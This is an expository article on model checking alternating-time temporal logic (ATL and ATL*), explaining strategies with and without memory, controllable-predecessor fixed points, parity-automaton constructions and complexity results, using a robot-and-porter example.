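# Model checking what agents with memory can enforce: alternating-time temporal logic and natural strategies

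## What does it mean to check what a coalition can enforce?

Alternating-time temporal logic (ATL) is a formal language for stating what a group of agents can bring about, whatever the other agents do. The agents may be robots, programs, people, or the environment in which a system runs. Model checking is an automatic procedure for deciding whether a statement in such a language holds in a finite model of a system.

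*Alternating-Time Temporal Logic*, by Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman, introduced the logic ATL at a conference in 1997 and appeared in full in 2002. The temporal logics of the time suited closed systems, whose behaviour depends only on their own state. Linear-time temporal logic (LTL) describes single executions and requires all of them to satisfy a formula. Computation tree logic (CTL) adds a choice between "on all executions" and "on some execution". Neither is suited to a component that controls only some of the choices in a system. One of the paper's examples is a protocol by which processors share memory. The CTL requirement was that a given processor always has some possible future in which it reads and writes, which holds if all the processors together could give it access. The ATL requirement is stronger because the processor must be able to get access no matter what the others do.

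An agent's plan may depend only on the present state, or on everything that has happened so far. Letting plans depend on the past sometimes doesn't change how much computation it takes to check what a coalition can enforce. In other cases, checking takes vastly more computation or becomes impossible. The effect depends on the goal, what the agents observe, and how their plans are written down.

### The model

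A *concurrent game structure* consists of

- a finite set of agents and a finite set of states;
- a finite set of atomic propositions and, for each state, a label listing the propositions true there;
- for each agent and each state, a non-empty set of actions available to that agent in that state;
- a transition function, which gives one next state for every state and every joint action (one available action per agent).

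All agents choose their actions at the same time, so none sees the others' choices first. Their joint action fully determines the next state. If the environment is unpredictable, the modeller adds it as another agent.

A small example is enough for most of what follows. A robot moves around a building with a hall h, two rooms a and b, and a waiting room w. A porter operates the doors of the two rooms.

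| State | Robot's choice | Porter's choice | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| h | left or right | none | a after left, b after right |
| a | none | release or hold | h after release, w after hold |
| b | none | release or hold | h after release, w after hold |
| w | none | none | h |

"None" means that the agent can only wait in that state. The only proposition true in each state is the state's own name, so the formula a is true only in room a. The model is *turn-based* because at most one agent has a real choice in each state. Concurrent game structures need not be turn-based.

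A *path* is an infinite sequence of states in which each state follows from the one before by some joint action, for instance h a h b w h a and so on. A *history* is a finite, non-empty beginning of a path, such as h a w h. Histories contain states but not actions. This makes no difference in the robot's building, where the actions can be inferred from the states, but in other models two joint actions may lead to the same state, and then the history does not show which occurred.

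### Strategies and their outcomes

A *coalition* is any set of agents, including the empty set and the set of all agents. Every agent outside it counts as an opponent. A *memoryless strategy* for an agent is a function that assigns each state an action available there. The robot has a choice only in the hall, so it has exactly two memoryless strategies, which are always going left there and always going right.

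A *perfect-recall strategy* maps each history to an action available in the history's last state. "Go left on the first visit to the hall, right on the second, left on the third" is a perfect-recall strategy but not a memoryless one, because it prescribes different actions in the same state. Even this four-state building has infinitely many perfect-recall strategies. Every memoryless strategy is a perfect-recall strategy that ignores all of the history but its last state.

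The rule "left, then right, then left" needs only one bit of memory, not the whole history. That bit records where the robot went last. A *finite-memory strategy* is a history-dependent strategy that a finite automaton with outputs can carry out. The automaton reads each new state, updates its own internal state and emits an action. *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic with Mean-Payoff Guarantees* (Najib, 2026) gives a similar example, in which two warehouse robots must keep serving two loading bays. A controller with two internal states is enough, since it only has to record which bay they served last.

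All these definitions assume that every agent sees the exact current state. Agents that see less need *uniform* strategies, which pick the same action whenever the observations are the same.

A strategy for a coalition consists of one strategy for each member. Its *outcomes* from a state q are all the paths from q on which each member always does what its strategy prescribes for the history so far, while the opponents do anything available to them. If the robot always goes left, the outcomes from h include h a h a h a …, on which the porter never holds the door, and h a w h a w …, on which the porter always does. They also include every path on which the porter sometimes holds the door and sometimes doesn't. A coalition *enforces* a goal if it has a strategy whose outcomes all satisfy the goal.

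Only the coalition has to follow a strategy. In *Natural Strategic Ability*, Jamroga, Malvone and Murano restrict the coalition to simple strategies but explicitly leave the opponents unrestricted, without even assuming that they follow a strategy. A coalition that can enforce an outcome therefore achieves it whether its opponents get in the way by accident or on purpose.

### ATL

ATL formulas come from the grammar

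φ ::= p | ¬φ | φ ∧ φ | ⟨⟨A⟩⟩X φ | ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ φ U φ | ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ φ W φ

where p is an atomic proposition and A a coalition. Negation and conjunction have their ordinary meaning. The other three forms are true in a state q if A has a strategy such that every outcome from q meets a condition:

- for X φ ("next"), the state right after q satisfies φ;
- for φ U ψ ("until"), some state on the path satisfies ψ, and all states before it satisfy φ;
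- for φ W ψ ("weak until"), either the same holds, or φ holds forever.

Two more operators are abbreviations. F φ ("eventually") stands for ⊤ U φ, where the formula ⊤ is always true, and G φ ("always") stands for φ W ⊥, where the formula ⊥ is never true.

Three statements about the building, all evaluated in the hall, show how this works.

The formula ⟨⟨robot⟩⟩F a means that the robot can reach a. It is true because the robot can go left from the hall, which leads to state a whatever the porter does.

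The formula ⟨⟨robot⟩⟩G ¬w means that the robot has a strategy that always avoids w, in every outcome. This is false because whatever strategy the robot uses, with or without memory, its first move takes it into one of the two rooms, where the porter may hold the door. At least one outcome therefore passes through w.

The formula ⟨⟨robot, porter⟩⟩G ¬w means that the robot and the porter together can always avoid w. It is true because if the porter always releases the door, they avoid w wherever the robot goes.

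The coalition in the third formula contains every agent, so it has no opponents and the formula means that some path avoids w. The empty coalition has no choices to make, so ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩ means "on all paths". "On some path" and "on all paths" are the two path quantifiers of CTL, so ATL includes CTL.

Formulas can nest. For example, ⟨⟨robot⟩⟩G(¬a ∧ ⟨⟨robot⟩⟩F a) means that the robot can forever stay out of a while always remaining able to reach it. This is true in the hall. If the robot always goes right, it never enters a, but in each state along the way it could switch to a strategy that reaches a. The two parts are consistent because the inner formula depends only on the state, not on the strategy chosen for the outer one.

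If a coalition can enforce a goal, its opponents cannot enforce the opposite, but it may be that neither side can enforce what it wants. Alur and colleagues show this with two players who each pick 1 or 2 at the same time, where p becomes true exactly if the picks agree. Player 1 cannot enforce p in the next state, and player 2 cannot enforce ¬p there, because each would have to know the other's pick first. In turn-based models, one side always has a winning strategy. The robot cannot always avoid w, so the porter alone can enforce F w, and only has to hold the first door to do it.

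Alur and colleagues built ATL from next, always and until. The grammar lists weak until separately because Laroussinie, Markey and Oreiby (2008) proved in *On the Expressiveness and Complexity of ATL* that no formula made from those three is equivalent to ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ φ W ψ in all models. On a single path, φ W ψ means "φ forever, or φ until ψ", but a coalition may have a strategy that guarantees φ W ψ while letting the opponents decide which of the two happens. In the building, for example, every path satisfies ¬w W w, so the robot enforces it trivially. But the robot can't enforce G ¬w, because the porter may hold a door, or ¬w U w, because the porter may never hold one.

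The proof uses two series of states, s₁, s₂, … and s′₁, s′₂, …, in a two-player game. The first player can enforce a certain weak-until goal from every s′ᵢ but from no sᵢ, while no formula of the original language with size up to i distinguishes sᵢ from s′ᵢ. A candidate translation of size n therefore fails for every i ≥ n. In turn-based models, the original language can define weak until by denying that the opponents can enforce a suitable until.

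### ATL*

In ATL, each ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ comes with exactly one temporal operator. ATL* allows any LTL formula as the goal, so temporal operators can be nested or combined with ∧ and ¬ under a single ⟨⟨A⟩⟩. In both logics, ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ means that A has a strategy whose outcomes all satisfy the goal.

"The robot can visit both rooms" becomes ⟨⟨robot⟩⟩(F a ∧ F b), which requires a single strategy that visits both. The ATL formula ⟨⟨robot⟩⟩F a ∧ ⟨⟨robot⟩⟩F b is weaker because it allows a different strategy for each room. Combining G and F expresses recurrence, so ⟨⟨robot⟩⟩G F a means that the robot can visit a infinitely often. Laroussinie and colleagues point out that ATL has no general equivalent for this. In a model with only one agent, an equivalent would give a CTL formula for "some path visits p infinitely often", and CTL has none. Recurrence matters because fairness assumptions take this form. An example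 from Alur and colleagues is the goal that either requests eventually stop or the system grants infinitely many of them.

### Automata and regular expressions

Several algorithms for these logics rely on finite automata, which recognise sets of finite words. A word is a sequence of letters, and a history is a word whose letters are states.

A *nondeterministic finite automaton* (NFA) has finitely many states, one initial and some accepting. For each state and letter, it has zero, one or several possible next states. It accepts a word if at least one way of reading the word from the initial state ends in an accepting state. A *deterministic finite automaton* (DFA) has exactly one next state for each state and letter, so it can read each word in only one way.

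An NFA with four states, 0 to 3, can recognise the words whose third letter from the end is a. In state 0 it can stay there on any letter, or move to 1 on the letter a. Any letter leads from 1 to 2, and any letter leads from 2 to 3, the accepting state, which has no outgoing transitions. Moving from 0 to 1 amounts to guessing that the a just read is third from the end.

The *subset construction* turns any NFA into a DFA that accepts the same words. Each DFA state is the set of states the NFA could be in after the letters read so far, and it is accepting if it contains an accepting NFA state. On the word h a h b, the DFA starts in {0}, moves through {0}, {0, 1} and {0, 2}, and accepts in {0, 3}. An NFA with n states yields at most 2ⁿ sets, and sometimes this growth is unavoidable. In the example, a DFA needs eight states because it has to track which of the last three letters were a. If the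 condition is on the k-th letter from the end instead of the third, the NFA has k + 1 states and the DFA needs 2ᵏ.

*Regular expressions* describe the same sets of words as finite automata, in a form that people can write down. Malvone (2023), in *The Impact of Strategies and Information in Model Checking for Multi-Agent Systems*, lists the usual three constructors: concatenation (·), choice (∪) and finite iteration (the star, which allows zero or more repetitions). For histories, it is convenient to use Boolean formulas as letters, each matching any state in which it is true. The condition from the example is then `⊤*·a·⊤·⊤`, which matches any finite sequence of states, followed by a state in which a is true, then any two states. An expression translates into an NFA of about the same size, but converting that NFA to a DFA may make it exponentially larger.

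### The problem and its input

Alur and colleagues state the model-checking problem for ATL as finding the states of a concurrent game structure in which a given formula is true. Garcia de Blas Garcia-Alcalde and Belardinelli (2025), in *ATL\*AS*, instead fix an initial state and ask whether the formula is true there. The difference is slight, because answering that question for each state in turn gives the full set. For the three statements about the robot, the sets are all four states, no states, and the states h, a and b. The last set excludes w because a path that starts in w has already failed to avoid w.

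For memoryless strategies an algorithm could in principle try them all, since a finite model has finitely many. With perfect recall that way is closed, and whether a better one exists, and at what price, is a question for complexity theory. The standard classes sort yes-or-no problems by the resources an algorithm needs as the input grows:

- **P**: a number of steps that is at most polynomial in the size of the input.
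- **NP**: every yes-answer has a short certificate that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. Deciding whether some assignment makes a Boolean formula true is the standard example, with the assignment as the certificate.
- **Δ₂P**: polynomial time for an algorithm that may call a solver for an NP problem as a subroutine, each call counting as one step. Later calls may depend on the answers to earlier ones.
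- **PSPACE**: a polynomial amount of memory, with no limit on time.
- **EXPTIME**: time up to 2 raised to a polynomial in the input size.
- **2EXPTIME**: time up to 2 raised to such an exponential.

Each class contains the ones before it. EXPTIME is strictly larger than P, and 2EXPTIME is strictly larger than EXPTIME. Laroussinie and colleagues make the usual assumption that P and NP differ and that the levels built on NP, such as Δ₂P, do not collapse into each other. A problem is *complete* for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as everything else in it, so a completeness result gives both an upper and a lower bound on the problem's difficulty. *Undecidable* problems are outside all these classes, because no algorithm gives the right answer on every input, however much time and memory it has. A problem can be undecidable even when the model is finite, because there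 may still be infinitely many strategies to search through.

All of these measures depend on what counts as the input. Alur and colleagues use the number of transitions, m. Each state contributes the product of the numbers of actions its agents have there, and m is the sum of these products. The building has 2 + 2 + 2 + 1 = 7 transitions. For a formula of length ℓ, their ATL model-checking algorithm takes time proportional to m · ℓ, and the problem is P-complete. But m can be far larger than the number of states, since ten agents with two actions each produce 1,024 transitions from a single state.

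Laroussinie and colleagues distinguish an explicit transition table from an implicit one, which uses a list of Boolean conditions on the agents' actions to determine the next state. The implicit table can be exponentially shorter, and ATL model checking with it is Δ₃P-complete, one level above Δ₂P.

Practical tools also compress the states. Thirty Boolean variables can describe more than a billion of them. *The Complexity of Verifying Strategic Abilities in Succinct Systems* (He, Mittelmann and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier result that ATL model checking, which is in P for an explicit table, becomes EXPTIME-complete when the model is written in a language of guarded commands based on the input of the model checker Mocha. The complexity rises because it is measured against the length of the input, which is now shorter, and not because the algorithm is slower. Most complexity results for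 these logics assume the explicit table, so "polynomial" in them means polynomial in the size of a model that may be exponentially larger than the file an engineer writes.

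## When does memory give a coalition no extra power?

If every agent sees the exact state, memory adds nothing in ATL. A coalition can enforce a goal with a perfect-recall strategy exactly when it can enforce it with a memoryless one. One half of this is immediate, since every memoryless strategy is also a perfect-recall strategy. The other half needs a proof, and the proof doubles as the model-checking algorithm. Alur and colleagues define ATL with strategies that may use the whole history, and then remark that memoryless ones would do. (For natural strategies the relationship is more intricate, as Jamroga and colleagues found.)

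Suppose the robot wants to reach room a and is in the hall for the tenth time without having got there. It has the same actions as on its first visit, the porter has the same replies, and the goal is still only to reach a. So the nine earlier visits don't change what the robot can achieve from here.

### Controllable predecessors

The algorithm repeats a single operation. For a coalition A and a set of states S, the *controllable predecessors* CPre(A, S) are the states in which the members of A have actions that put the next state in S, whatever the opponents do at that moment. In the building,

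- CPre({robot}, {a}) = {h}, because the robot can go left;
- CPre({robot}, {h}) = {w}, because in either room the porter may hold the door;
- CPre({porter}, {h}) = {a, b, w}, because the porter may also release it.

This is the meaning of ⟨⟨A⟩⟩X, so checking a "next" goal takes one application of the operator. Memory can't help with such a goal, because the only choice that matters is made when the history contains just the current state.

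### Reaching a goal

Write [φ] for the set of states where φ is true. To find where A can enforce φ U ψ, start from the states where ψ already holds and work backwards:

W₀ = [ψ]

Wᵢ₊₁ = Wᵢ ∪ ([φ] ∩ CPre(A, Wᵢ))

The algorithm stops when a round adds nothing. Every earlier round adds at least one state, so there are at most as many rounds as states. For a plain reachability goal F ψ, φ is ⊤ and the intersection drops out. Here is the run for ⟨⟨robot⟩⟩F a:

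| Stage | Winning set | Why the new state joins |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | {a} | the goal holds there |
| 1 | {a, h} | from h, the robot can go left to a |
| 2 | {a, h, w} | w leads only to h |
| 3 | all states | from b, the porter can choose only between h and w, and both are in the set |

Room b joins at stage 3. It cannot join at stage 2 because the porter could send the robot to the waiting room, which, unlike the hall, is not in the stage 1 set.

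The stages give a memoryless strategy. When a state joins at stage i + 1, some joint action of the coalition guarantees that the next state is in Wᵢ, and the strategy always plays that action in that state. Each step then moves the play to a state that joined earlier, so the play reaches the goal in at most as many steps as the starting state's stage number. In the building, the strategy's only nontrivial choice is "in h, go left", and the slowest outcome, b w h a, takes three steps.

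The stage numbers are essential because an action has to bring the goal closer, not just keep it attainable. Going right from the hall also leads to a winning state, since the robot can still reach a from b. But a robot that always goes right may move between h and b forever, staying in the winning set but never reaching a.

Perfect recall cannot succeed where the algorithm finds no memoryless strategy. A state outside the final set W does not satisfy ψ, because W contains all of [ψ]. If it does not satisfy φ either, the goal has already failed. Otherwise the state is not in CPre(A, W), so whatever joint action the coalition's strategy prescribes, however much of the history it uses, the opponents have a reply that leads outside W again. The same argument applies at each later state with the longer history, which gives an outcome that never achieves the goal.

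A strategy enforces a goal only if all its outcomes satisfy the goal, so one bad outcome is enough to defeat the strategy. The opponents don't need a strategy that guarantees such an outcome. They might have to know the coalition's action in advance to pick the reply that leads to it, as in the game where two players choose 1 or 2 at the same time.

### Staying safe

For a safety goal G φ the algorithm runs in the other direction. It starts with all the states that satisfy φ and removes those that the coalition cannot hold:

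V₀ = [φ]

Vᵢ₊₁ = [φ] ∩ CPre(A, Vᵢ)

For ⟨⟨robot⟩⟩G ¬w, the successive sets are {h, a, b}, {h} and the empty set. The first step removes the two rooms because the porter can hold the door in either. The second step removes the hall because both of its exits lead to a removed room. If the porter joins the coalition, {h, a, b} is stable from the start because the porter can release every door.

In each state of the final set, the coalition has a joint action that keeps the next state in the set. Fixing one such action for each state gives a memoryless strategy that satisfies φ forever. The strategy doesn't need stage numbers, because the coalition only has to stay in the set. From a state that the algorithm removed in round i, every coalition strategy has an outcome that violates φ within i steps.

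Until and weak until share one equation, Z = [ψ] ∪ ([φ] ∩ CPre(A, Z)). Its smallest solution is the set of states where A can enforce φ U ψ, which Laroussinie and colleagues write as a least fixed point, and its largest solution is the set where A can enforce φ W ψ. Suppose the porter is the coalition, with φ = ¬w and ψ = a. The smallest solution is {a}, since the porter cannot make the robot go left. The largest is {h, a, b}, because the porter can keep the robot out of w by releasing every door, although the robot decides whether it ever visits a.

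### Formulas inside formulas

The algorithm evaluates nested formulas from the inside out. It computes the states where the innermost ability formula holds, gives them a new label, and treats that label as an atomic proposition. At each level, the perfect-recall and memoryless readings give the same set of states. Negating a formula gives the complement of its set, so the two readings also give the same result for negated formulas and, by induction, for all of ATL.

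In ⟨⟨robot⟩⟩G(¬a ∧ ⟨⟨robot⟩⟩F a), the inner formula ⟨⟨robot⟩⟩F a holds in every state, as the table showed. The whole formula therefore reduces to the safety goal ⟨⟨robot⟩⟩G ¬a, which holds in {h, b, w} with the strategy "go right". The inner formula uses the strategy "go left". Both strategies can be memoryless because each ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ may use its own.

### The running time

A direct implementation can be slower than the m · ℓ bound for a model with m transitions and a formula of length ℓ, because each round may examine all m transitions and there may be as many rounds as states. To avoid this extra factor, Alur and colleagues turn the model into a two-player, turn-based game by adding a state for every joint action of the coalition. The first player moves from an original state to one of these new states, and the second player then picks among the results that the action allows. With the robot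 as the coalition, the building model grows from four states to nine, with twelve transitions. For safety goals, the new states count as safe.

Reachability in such a game takes linear time. For each new state, the algorithm can count the successors not yet in the winning set. When an original state joins the set, the algorithm subtracts one from the count of each new state leading to it. When a count reaches zero, the corresponding coalition action is good, so the original state where it is available joins too. The algorithm handles each transition once, so it takes time proportional to m for each operator in the formula and m · ℓ overall.

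P-completeness also requires a lower bound. The turn-based game is an AND–OR graph, where some states need one good successor and others need all their successors to be good. Reachability in these graphs is P-hard, so ATL model checking is P-hard even for the single formula ⟨⟨a⟩⟩F p and turn-based models. CTL has the same m · ℓ bound, but for a fixed formula it needs only nondeterministic logarithmic space, a class inside P, because its reachability questions concern ordinary graphs. The difficulty for ATL comes from repeating the CPre step, since Laroussinie and colleagues proved that circuits of constant depth and polynomial size can compute a single step when the transition table is explicit.

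With an implicit table, checking even one step is hard. It requires deciding whether some joint action of the coalition works against all replies, and the number of joint actions may be exponential in the number of agents. This problem is complete for Σ₂P, the class of questions with one "there exists" followed by one "for all". Jamroga and Dix claimed in 2005 that all of ATL model checking had this complexity. Laroussinie and colleagues traced the error to negation, since when the coalition has no strategy, its opponents need not have one for the opposite goal. A full check must use the answers to many such questions, which raises the complexity to Δ₃P.

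### Models given as programs

All of this assumes that the input is a list of states, which is rarely the case for verification tools. *On the Complexity of Practical ATL Model Checking* (van der Hoek, Lomuscio and Wooldridge, 2006) studies a simplified version of the input language of the model checker Mocha. A program in this language has one module for each agent. Each module controls some Boolean variables and has a list of guarded commands, which are assignments it may carry out when a condition holds. For example, one module in the paper sets a variable to true or false at the start and flips it at every later step.

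Expanding the program into a table and running the fixed-point algorithm takes exponential time, and no algorithm does fundamentally better in the worst case, because ATL model checking for these programs is EXPTIME-complete. The lower bound comes from a game in which two players take turns changing at most one of their own variables, and a player wins by making a given formula true. Three modules are enough to describe the game, one for each player and one to track whose turn it is. Memoryless strategies suffice in this game, as van der Hoek and colleagues point out, so recall is not what makes the problem hard. Winning may still take a number of moves exponential in the number of variables.

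If "next" is the only temporal operator, the problem's complexity drops to PSPACE-complete, because the formula limits how many steps the algorithm has to look ahead.

To avoid the expansion, tools store whole sets of states as Boolean expressions. This suits the fixed-point algorithm well because it operates only on sets, and Mocha implements it with binary decision diagrams, which represent such expressions compactly. This often helps in practice, but Alur and colleagues note that in the worst case, even one CPre step may require polynomial space or nondeterministic exponential time for models described by Boolean variables.

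### Memoryless strategies with partial observation

The fixed-point method fails under partial observation, even when agents have no memory. A uniform strategy must pick the same action in states the agent cannot tell apart, so the algorithm has to search for a whole strategy instead of choosing the best action for each state separately. For explicit models, this raises the complexity of ATL model checking from P to Δ₂P.

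He and colleagues proved that model checking both ATL and ATL* with uniform memoryless strategies is complete for P^NEXPTIME when Boolean formulas describe the model. This class contains the problems solvable in polynomial time with calls to a solver for NEXPTIME problems, and is the counterpart of Δ₂P one exponential higher. A NEXPTIME problem is one whose yes-answers have certificates of at most exponential length that an algorithm can check in exponential time. A memoryless strategy can serve as such a certificate because it is a table with one entry for each of exponentially many states. But a formula with nested or negated abilities needs several searches for strategies, with later searches depending on earlier results.

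| Logic and strategies | Explicit model | Succinct model |
|---|---|---|
| ATL, full observation | P-complete | EXPTIME-complete |
| ATL, uniform memoryless | Δ₂P-complete | P^NEXPTIME-complete |
| ATL*, uniform memoryless | PSPACE-complete | P^NEXPTIME-complete |

In the last column, ATL* is no harder to model-check than ATL because translating its goals into automata takes exponential time, and the algorithm already takes exponential time to expand the model.

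The result corrects *The Complexity of Model Checking Succinct Multiagent Systems*, in which Huang, Chen and Su claimed NEXPTIME-completeness. According to He and colleagues, both halves of the earlier proof fail. The lower bound relied on a formula with a single "next", and checking such formulas takes only polynomial space. The upper bound relied on an exponential-time procedure that alternates polynomially many times between "there exists" and "for all", which is not known to fit into NEXPTIME. The corrected classification also covers the different syntax Huang and colleagues used, which has separate operators for choosing a strategy and for quantifying over paths.

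Whether a single "next" is an easy case depends on where the strategy must succeed. If it only has to work from the actual state, only the actions chosen there matter, and any legal choice extends to a uniform strategy. If it must work from every state that some coalition member considers possible, model checking is P^NEXPTIME-complete even for formulas whose only temporal operator is "next", as He and colleagues show.

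### The first goal that needs memory

Suppose the robot must visit both rooms in the building, where everyone sees everything. The ATL* formula is ⟨⟨robot⟩⟩(F a ∧ F b), evaluated in the hall. The robot has two memoryless strategies: always go left, which never reaches b, or always go right, which never reaches a. With memory, it can go left on its first visit to the hall and right on every later one. This succeeds whatever the porter does, since both the open door and the waiting room lead back to the hall.

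The argument from the tenth visit to the hall no longer works, because what the robot still has to do there depends on which room it has already visited, and the state h does not record that. If the robot starts in a, "always go right" is enough, because the starting state already counts as a visit to a.

An ATL formula can avoid this problem by nesting ⟨⟨robot⟩⟩ operators. The formula ⟨⟨robot⟩⟩F(a ∧ ⟨⟨robot⟩⟩F b) is true in the hall even with memoryless strategies, because the robot can go left until it reaches a and then adopt a new strategy for b. The ATL* formula has only one ⟨⟨robot⟩⟩, so a single strategy must prescribe both turns. That strategy needs at least one bit of memory, which a small automaton running alongside the model can supply.

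## How do automata check goals that need memory?

To check a goal such as visiting both rooms, the ATL* algorithm runs an automaton alongside the model. The automaton's state summarises the parts of the history that still matter for the goal.

### Automata for infinite paths

A DFA accepts or rejects a word when the word ends, but the paths of a concurrent game structure never end. A *deterministic parity automaton* is a DFA with one change: instead of marking some states as accepting, it gives each state a natural number, called its *priority*. On an infinite path the automaton passes through infinitely many states, and it accepts if the smallest priority that occurs infinitely often is even. (Some authors use the largest priority instead, which makes no real difference.)

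For the goal F a ∧ F b, four states are enough: ∅, {a}, {b} and {a, b}, named after the rooms visited so far. The state {a, b} has priority 0 and the others have priority 1. Once the automaton is in {a, b} it stays there, so it accepts exactly the paths that visit both rooms.

Some goals need a third priority. One is G F w → G F a, which means that if the robot has to wait infinitely often, it also visits a infinitely often. The automaton for this goal only needs to record what it has just read, with priority 0 after a, 1 after w and 2 after h or b. On the path h b h b …, the robot never waits, so the goal holds, and the automaton accepts because only priority 2 occurs. It rejects h b w h b w …, where the smallest recurring priority is 1. If the robot goes left instead, priority 0 recurs and the automaton accepts whatever the porter does.

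### From formula to game

Najib describes the full procedure. It begins, like the algorithm for ATL, with the innermost ability formulas. Consider

⟨⟨robot⟩⟩(F b ∧ G F ⟨⟨porter⟩⟩X w).

The inner formula is true in states a and b, where the porter can hold the door. The algorithm gives both states a new label p and replaces the inner formula with p, which leaves the ordinary LTL goal F b ∧ G F p. The robot enforces this goal by always going right. The replacement is sound because the truth of an ability formula depends only on the current state, not on how the play reached it. It would fail if, for example, agents had a budget that earlier moves could use up.

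Next, the algorithm translates the LTL goal into a deterministic parity automaton. The automaton has to be deterministic because the opponents help decide what happens later. A nondeterministic automaton could check F G ¬w ("from some point on, the robot never waits") by guessing when the last visit to w is over. On a complete path, one correct guess is enough. In a game, someone would have to make the guess while the porter can still hold another door. A deterministic parity automaton can check this goal without guessing by assigning priority 1 after w and priority 2 after every other state.

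The third step forms the *product*, whose states are pairs (s, q) of a model state and an automaton state. Whenever the model moves, the automaton reads the new label and moves too.

The algorithm then splits each round into a coalition move and an opponent move, with an intermediate vertex between them. The ATL algorithm does this too, but ATL* requires more care with "next". An intermediate vertex has the same label as the state before the move, so if it counted as a separate step, ⟨⟨robot⟩⟩X a would be false in the hall, even though the robot can satisfy X a by going left. Najib's construction therefore moves the automaton once per round, not once per vertex.

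Splitting the round also lets the opponents see the coalition's action before they reply. This does not disadvantage the coalition, because its strategy must succeed on every outcome anyway. Seeing the action would matter if agents could randomise, because a player who tosses a coin to pick 1 or 2 benefits when the other player cannot see the result.

The remaining problem is to solve a *parity game*. Two players move a token along the edges of a finite directed graph forever. Each vertex has a priority and belongs to one player, who chooses the next edge whenever the token is there. Player 1, who stands for the coalition, wins if the smallest priority that occurs infinitely often is even, and player 2 wins otherwise. The original formula is true in a state s if player 1 wins from the vertex that pairs s with the automaton's starting state.

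Parity games are *positionally determined*, meaning that from every vertex, one of the players has a winning strategy that depends only on the current vertex. Deciding which player wins is in NP ∩ coNP, as *Lasso Games* (2026) notes, so both yes and no answers have short certificates. The winner's positional strategy can serve as the certificate, because once it is fixed, only the opponent has choices left and the result is easy to check.

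### The robot visits both rooms

For F a ∧ F b, the building and the automaton have four states each, which gives sixteen pairs. Eleven of these can occur in a play that starts in the hall. The pair (a, ∅), for example, cannot occur, because the automaton records the visit as soon as the robot enters the room.

The automaton never leaves {a, b}, so the robot wins exactly if it gets there. The parity game is thus a reachability game on the product, and the backward search from ATL solves it:

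| Stage | Pairs that join | Why they join |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | all pairs with {a, b} | the robot has visited both rooms |
| 1 | (h, {a}), (h, {b}) | the robot can turn towards the missing room |
| 2 | (w, {a}), (w, {b}) | w leads only to h |
| 3 | (a, {a}), (b, {b}) | the porter can choose only between h and w |
| 4 | (h, ∅) | either turn leads to a pair from stage 3 |

The robot therefore wins from the hall in at most four steps, for instance along h a w h b. In the hall, it goes left if the automaton is in state ∅ or {b}, and right if the automaton is in {a}. In {a, b}, it can go either way.

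This strategy is memoryless on the product but not on the building, where it prescribes different turns in the same state h. To follow it in the building, the robot runs the automaton itself and chooses each turn based on the automaton's current state. It is therefore a finite-memory strategy whose only memory is the automaton's state.

The same holds for every ATL* goal. Positional strategies are enough to win the parity game, so a coalition never needs more memory than the automaton has states. If the coalition has several members, each can run its own copy of the automaton, since they all see the same states. This is one explanation for Alur and colleagues' remark that replacing perfect recall with finite memory doesn't change the truth of any ATL* formula in a finite model.

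The size of the automaton is only an upper limit on how many internal states the robot needs. Two are enough instead of four, since the robot only has to record whether it has been in *a* yet.

### Where the two exponentials come from

Model checking ATL* is 2EXPTIME-complete. Both exponentials come from translating the goal into a deterministic automaton. An LTL formula of length ℓ yields a nondeterministic automaton with up to 2^O(ℓ) states, where O(ℓ) means at most a constant times ℓ. Making that automaton deterministic can add a second exponential, giving up to 2^(2^O(ℓ)) states.

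Solving the game could have added a third. Standard algorithms take time roughly V^c for a game with V vertices and c priorities, and V is already doubly exponential. But the number of priorities is only singly exponential, and

(2^(2^(xℓ)))^(2^(yℓ)) = 2^(2^((x+y)ℓ)),

which is still doubly exponential.

For any fixed formula, by contrast, the running time is polynomial in the size of the model. Alur and colleagues show that the problem is then P-complete, as it is for ATL. But the degree of the polynomial may grow exponentially with the length of the formula, so this bound is weaker than the ATL bound of m · ℓ.

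For the matching lower bound, Alur and colleagues use the *realizability* problem for LTL, which was already known to be 2EXPTIME-hard. Two players take turns setting the truth values of some propositions, and the question is whether the second player can make the resulting infinite sequence satisfy a given LTL formula ψ. The game translates directly into a turn-based model whose states list the current truth values and whose turn it is, and the question becomes whether ⟨⟨2⟩⟩ψ holds in some state. Realizability is this hard even for a fixed number of propositions, so the lower bound holds even on one small model where only the formula varies.

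With memoryless strategies, ATL* model checking is only PSPACE-complete. An algorithm can guess one action per state for the coalition, remove the transitions this rules out, and check that every remaining path satisfies the LTL goal. It cannot reuse the product, because a positional strategy there may act differently in (h, {a}) and (h, {b}), while a memoryless strategy must choose the same action in both. Recall therefore raises the complexity of ATL* from PSPACE to 2EXPTIME, although it does not raise the complexity of ATL under full observation.

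Many useful goals that need memory, such as fairness, take much less computation to check, though. A weak-fairness constraint requires that some set of moves is infinitely often either unavailable or taken. Alur and colleagues check ATL formulas under w such constraints in time proportional to m² · w³ · ℓ, by adding counters that cycle through the constraints. Strong fairness, which requires that moves available infinitely often are also taken infinitely often, makes the problem PSPACE-complete.

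GR(1) goals, which are common in controller synthesis, are another example. They have the form "if every condition in one list holds infinitely often, then so does every condition in a second list". Najib gives an automaton for them with three priorities and a number of states proportional to the product of the two lists' lengths. The parity game therefore has polynomial size, and it can be solved in polynomial time because the number of priorities is fixed at three.

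### Paths that end

Many processes end, such as board games, negotiations and business transactions. *Alternating-time Temporal Logic on Finite Traces* (Belardinelli, Lomuscio and colleagues, 2018) adapts ATL* to these processes by marking some states of the model as final. The formula ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ψ then means that A has a strategy such that every finite path consistent with it that ends in a final state satisfies ψ.

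Ordinary automata are therefore sufficient. The algorithm translates the goal into an NFA, with one exponential blowup, and then into a DFA by the subset construction, with a second. It then forms the product of the DFA and the model. A pair (s, d) is unsafe if the model state s is final and the DFA state d is not accepting, because the path could end there with the goal unmet. All other pairs are safe. The coalition has to stay among the safe pairs, and the ATL algorithm for safety goals decides in linear time whether it can.

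Suppose w is the only final state of the building. From the hall, the robot can no longer enforce F a ∧ F b, since the porter can hold the first door and the path may end after a single visit. It can still enforce F a by always going left. The robot and the porter together can enforce any formula, even ⊥, because they can avoid w forever, and then no finite path counts as an outcome. A modeller using this logic therefore has to check separately that the coalition cannot succeed by never reaching a final state.

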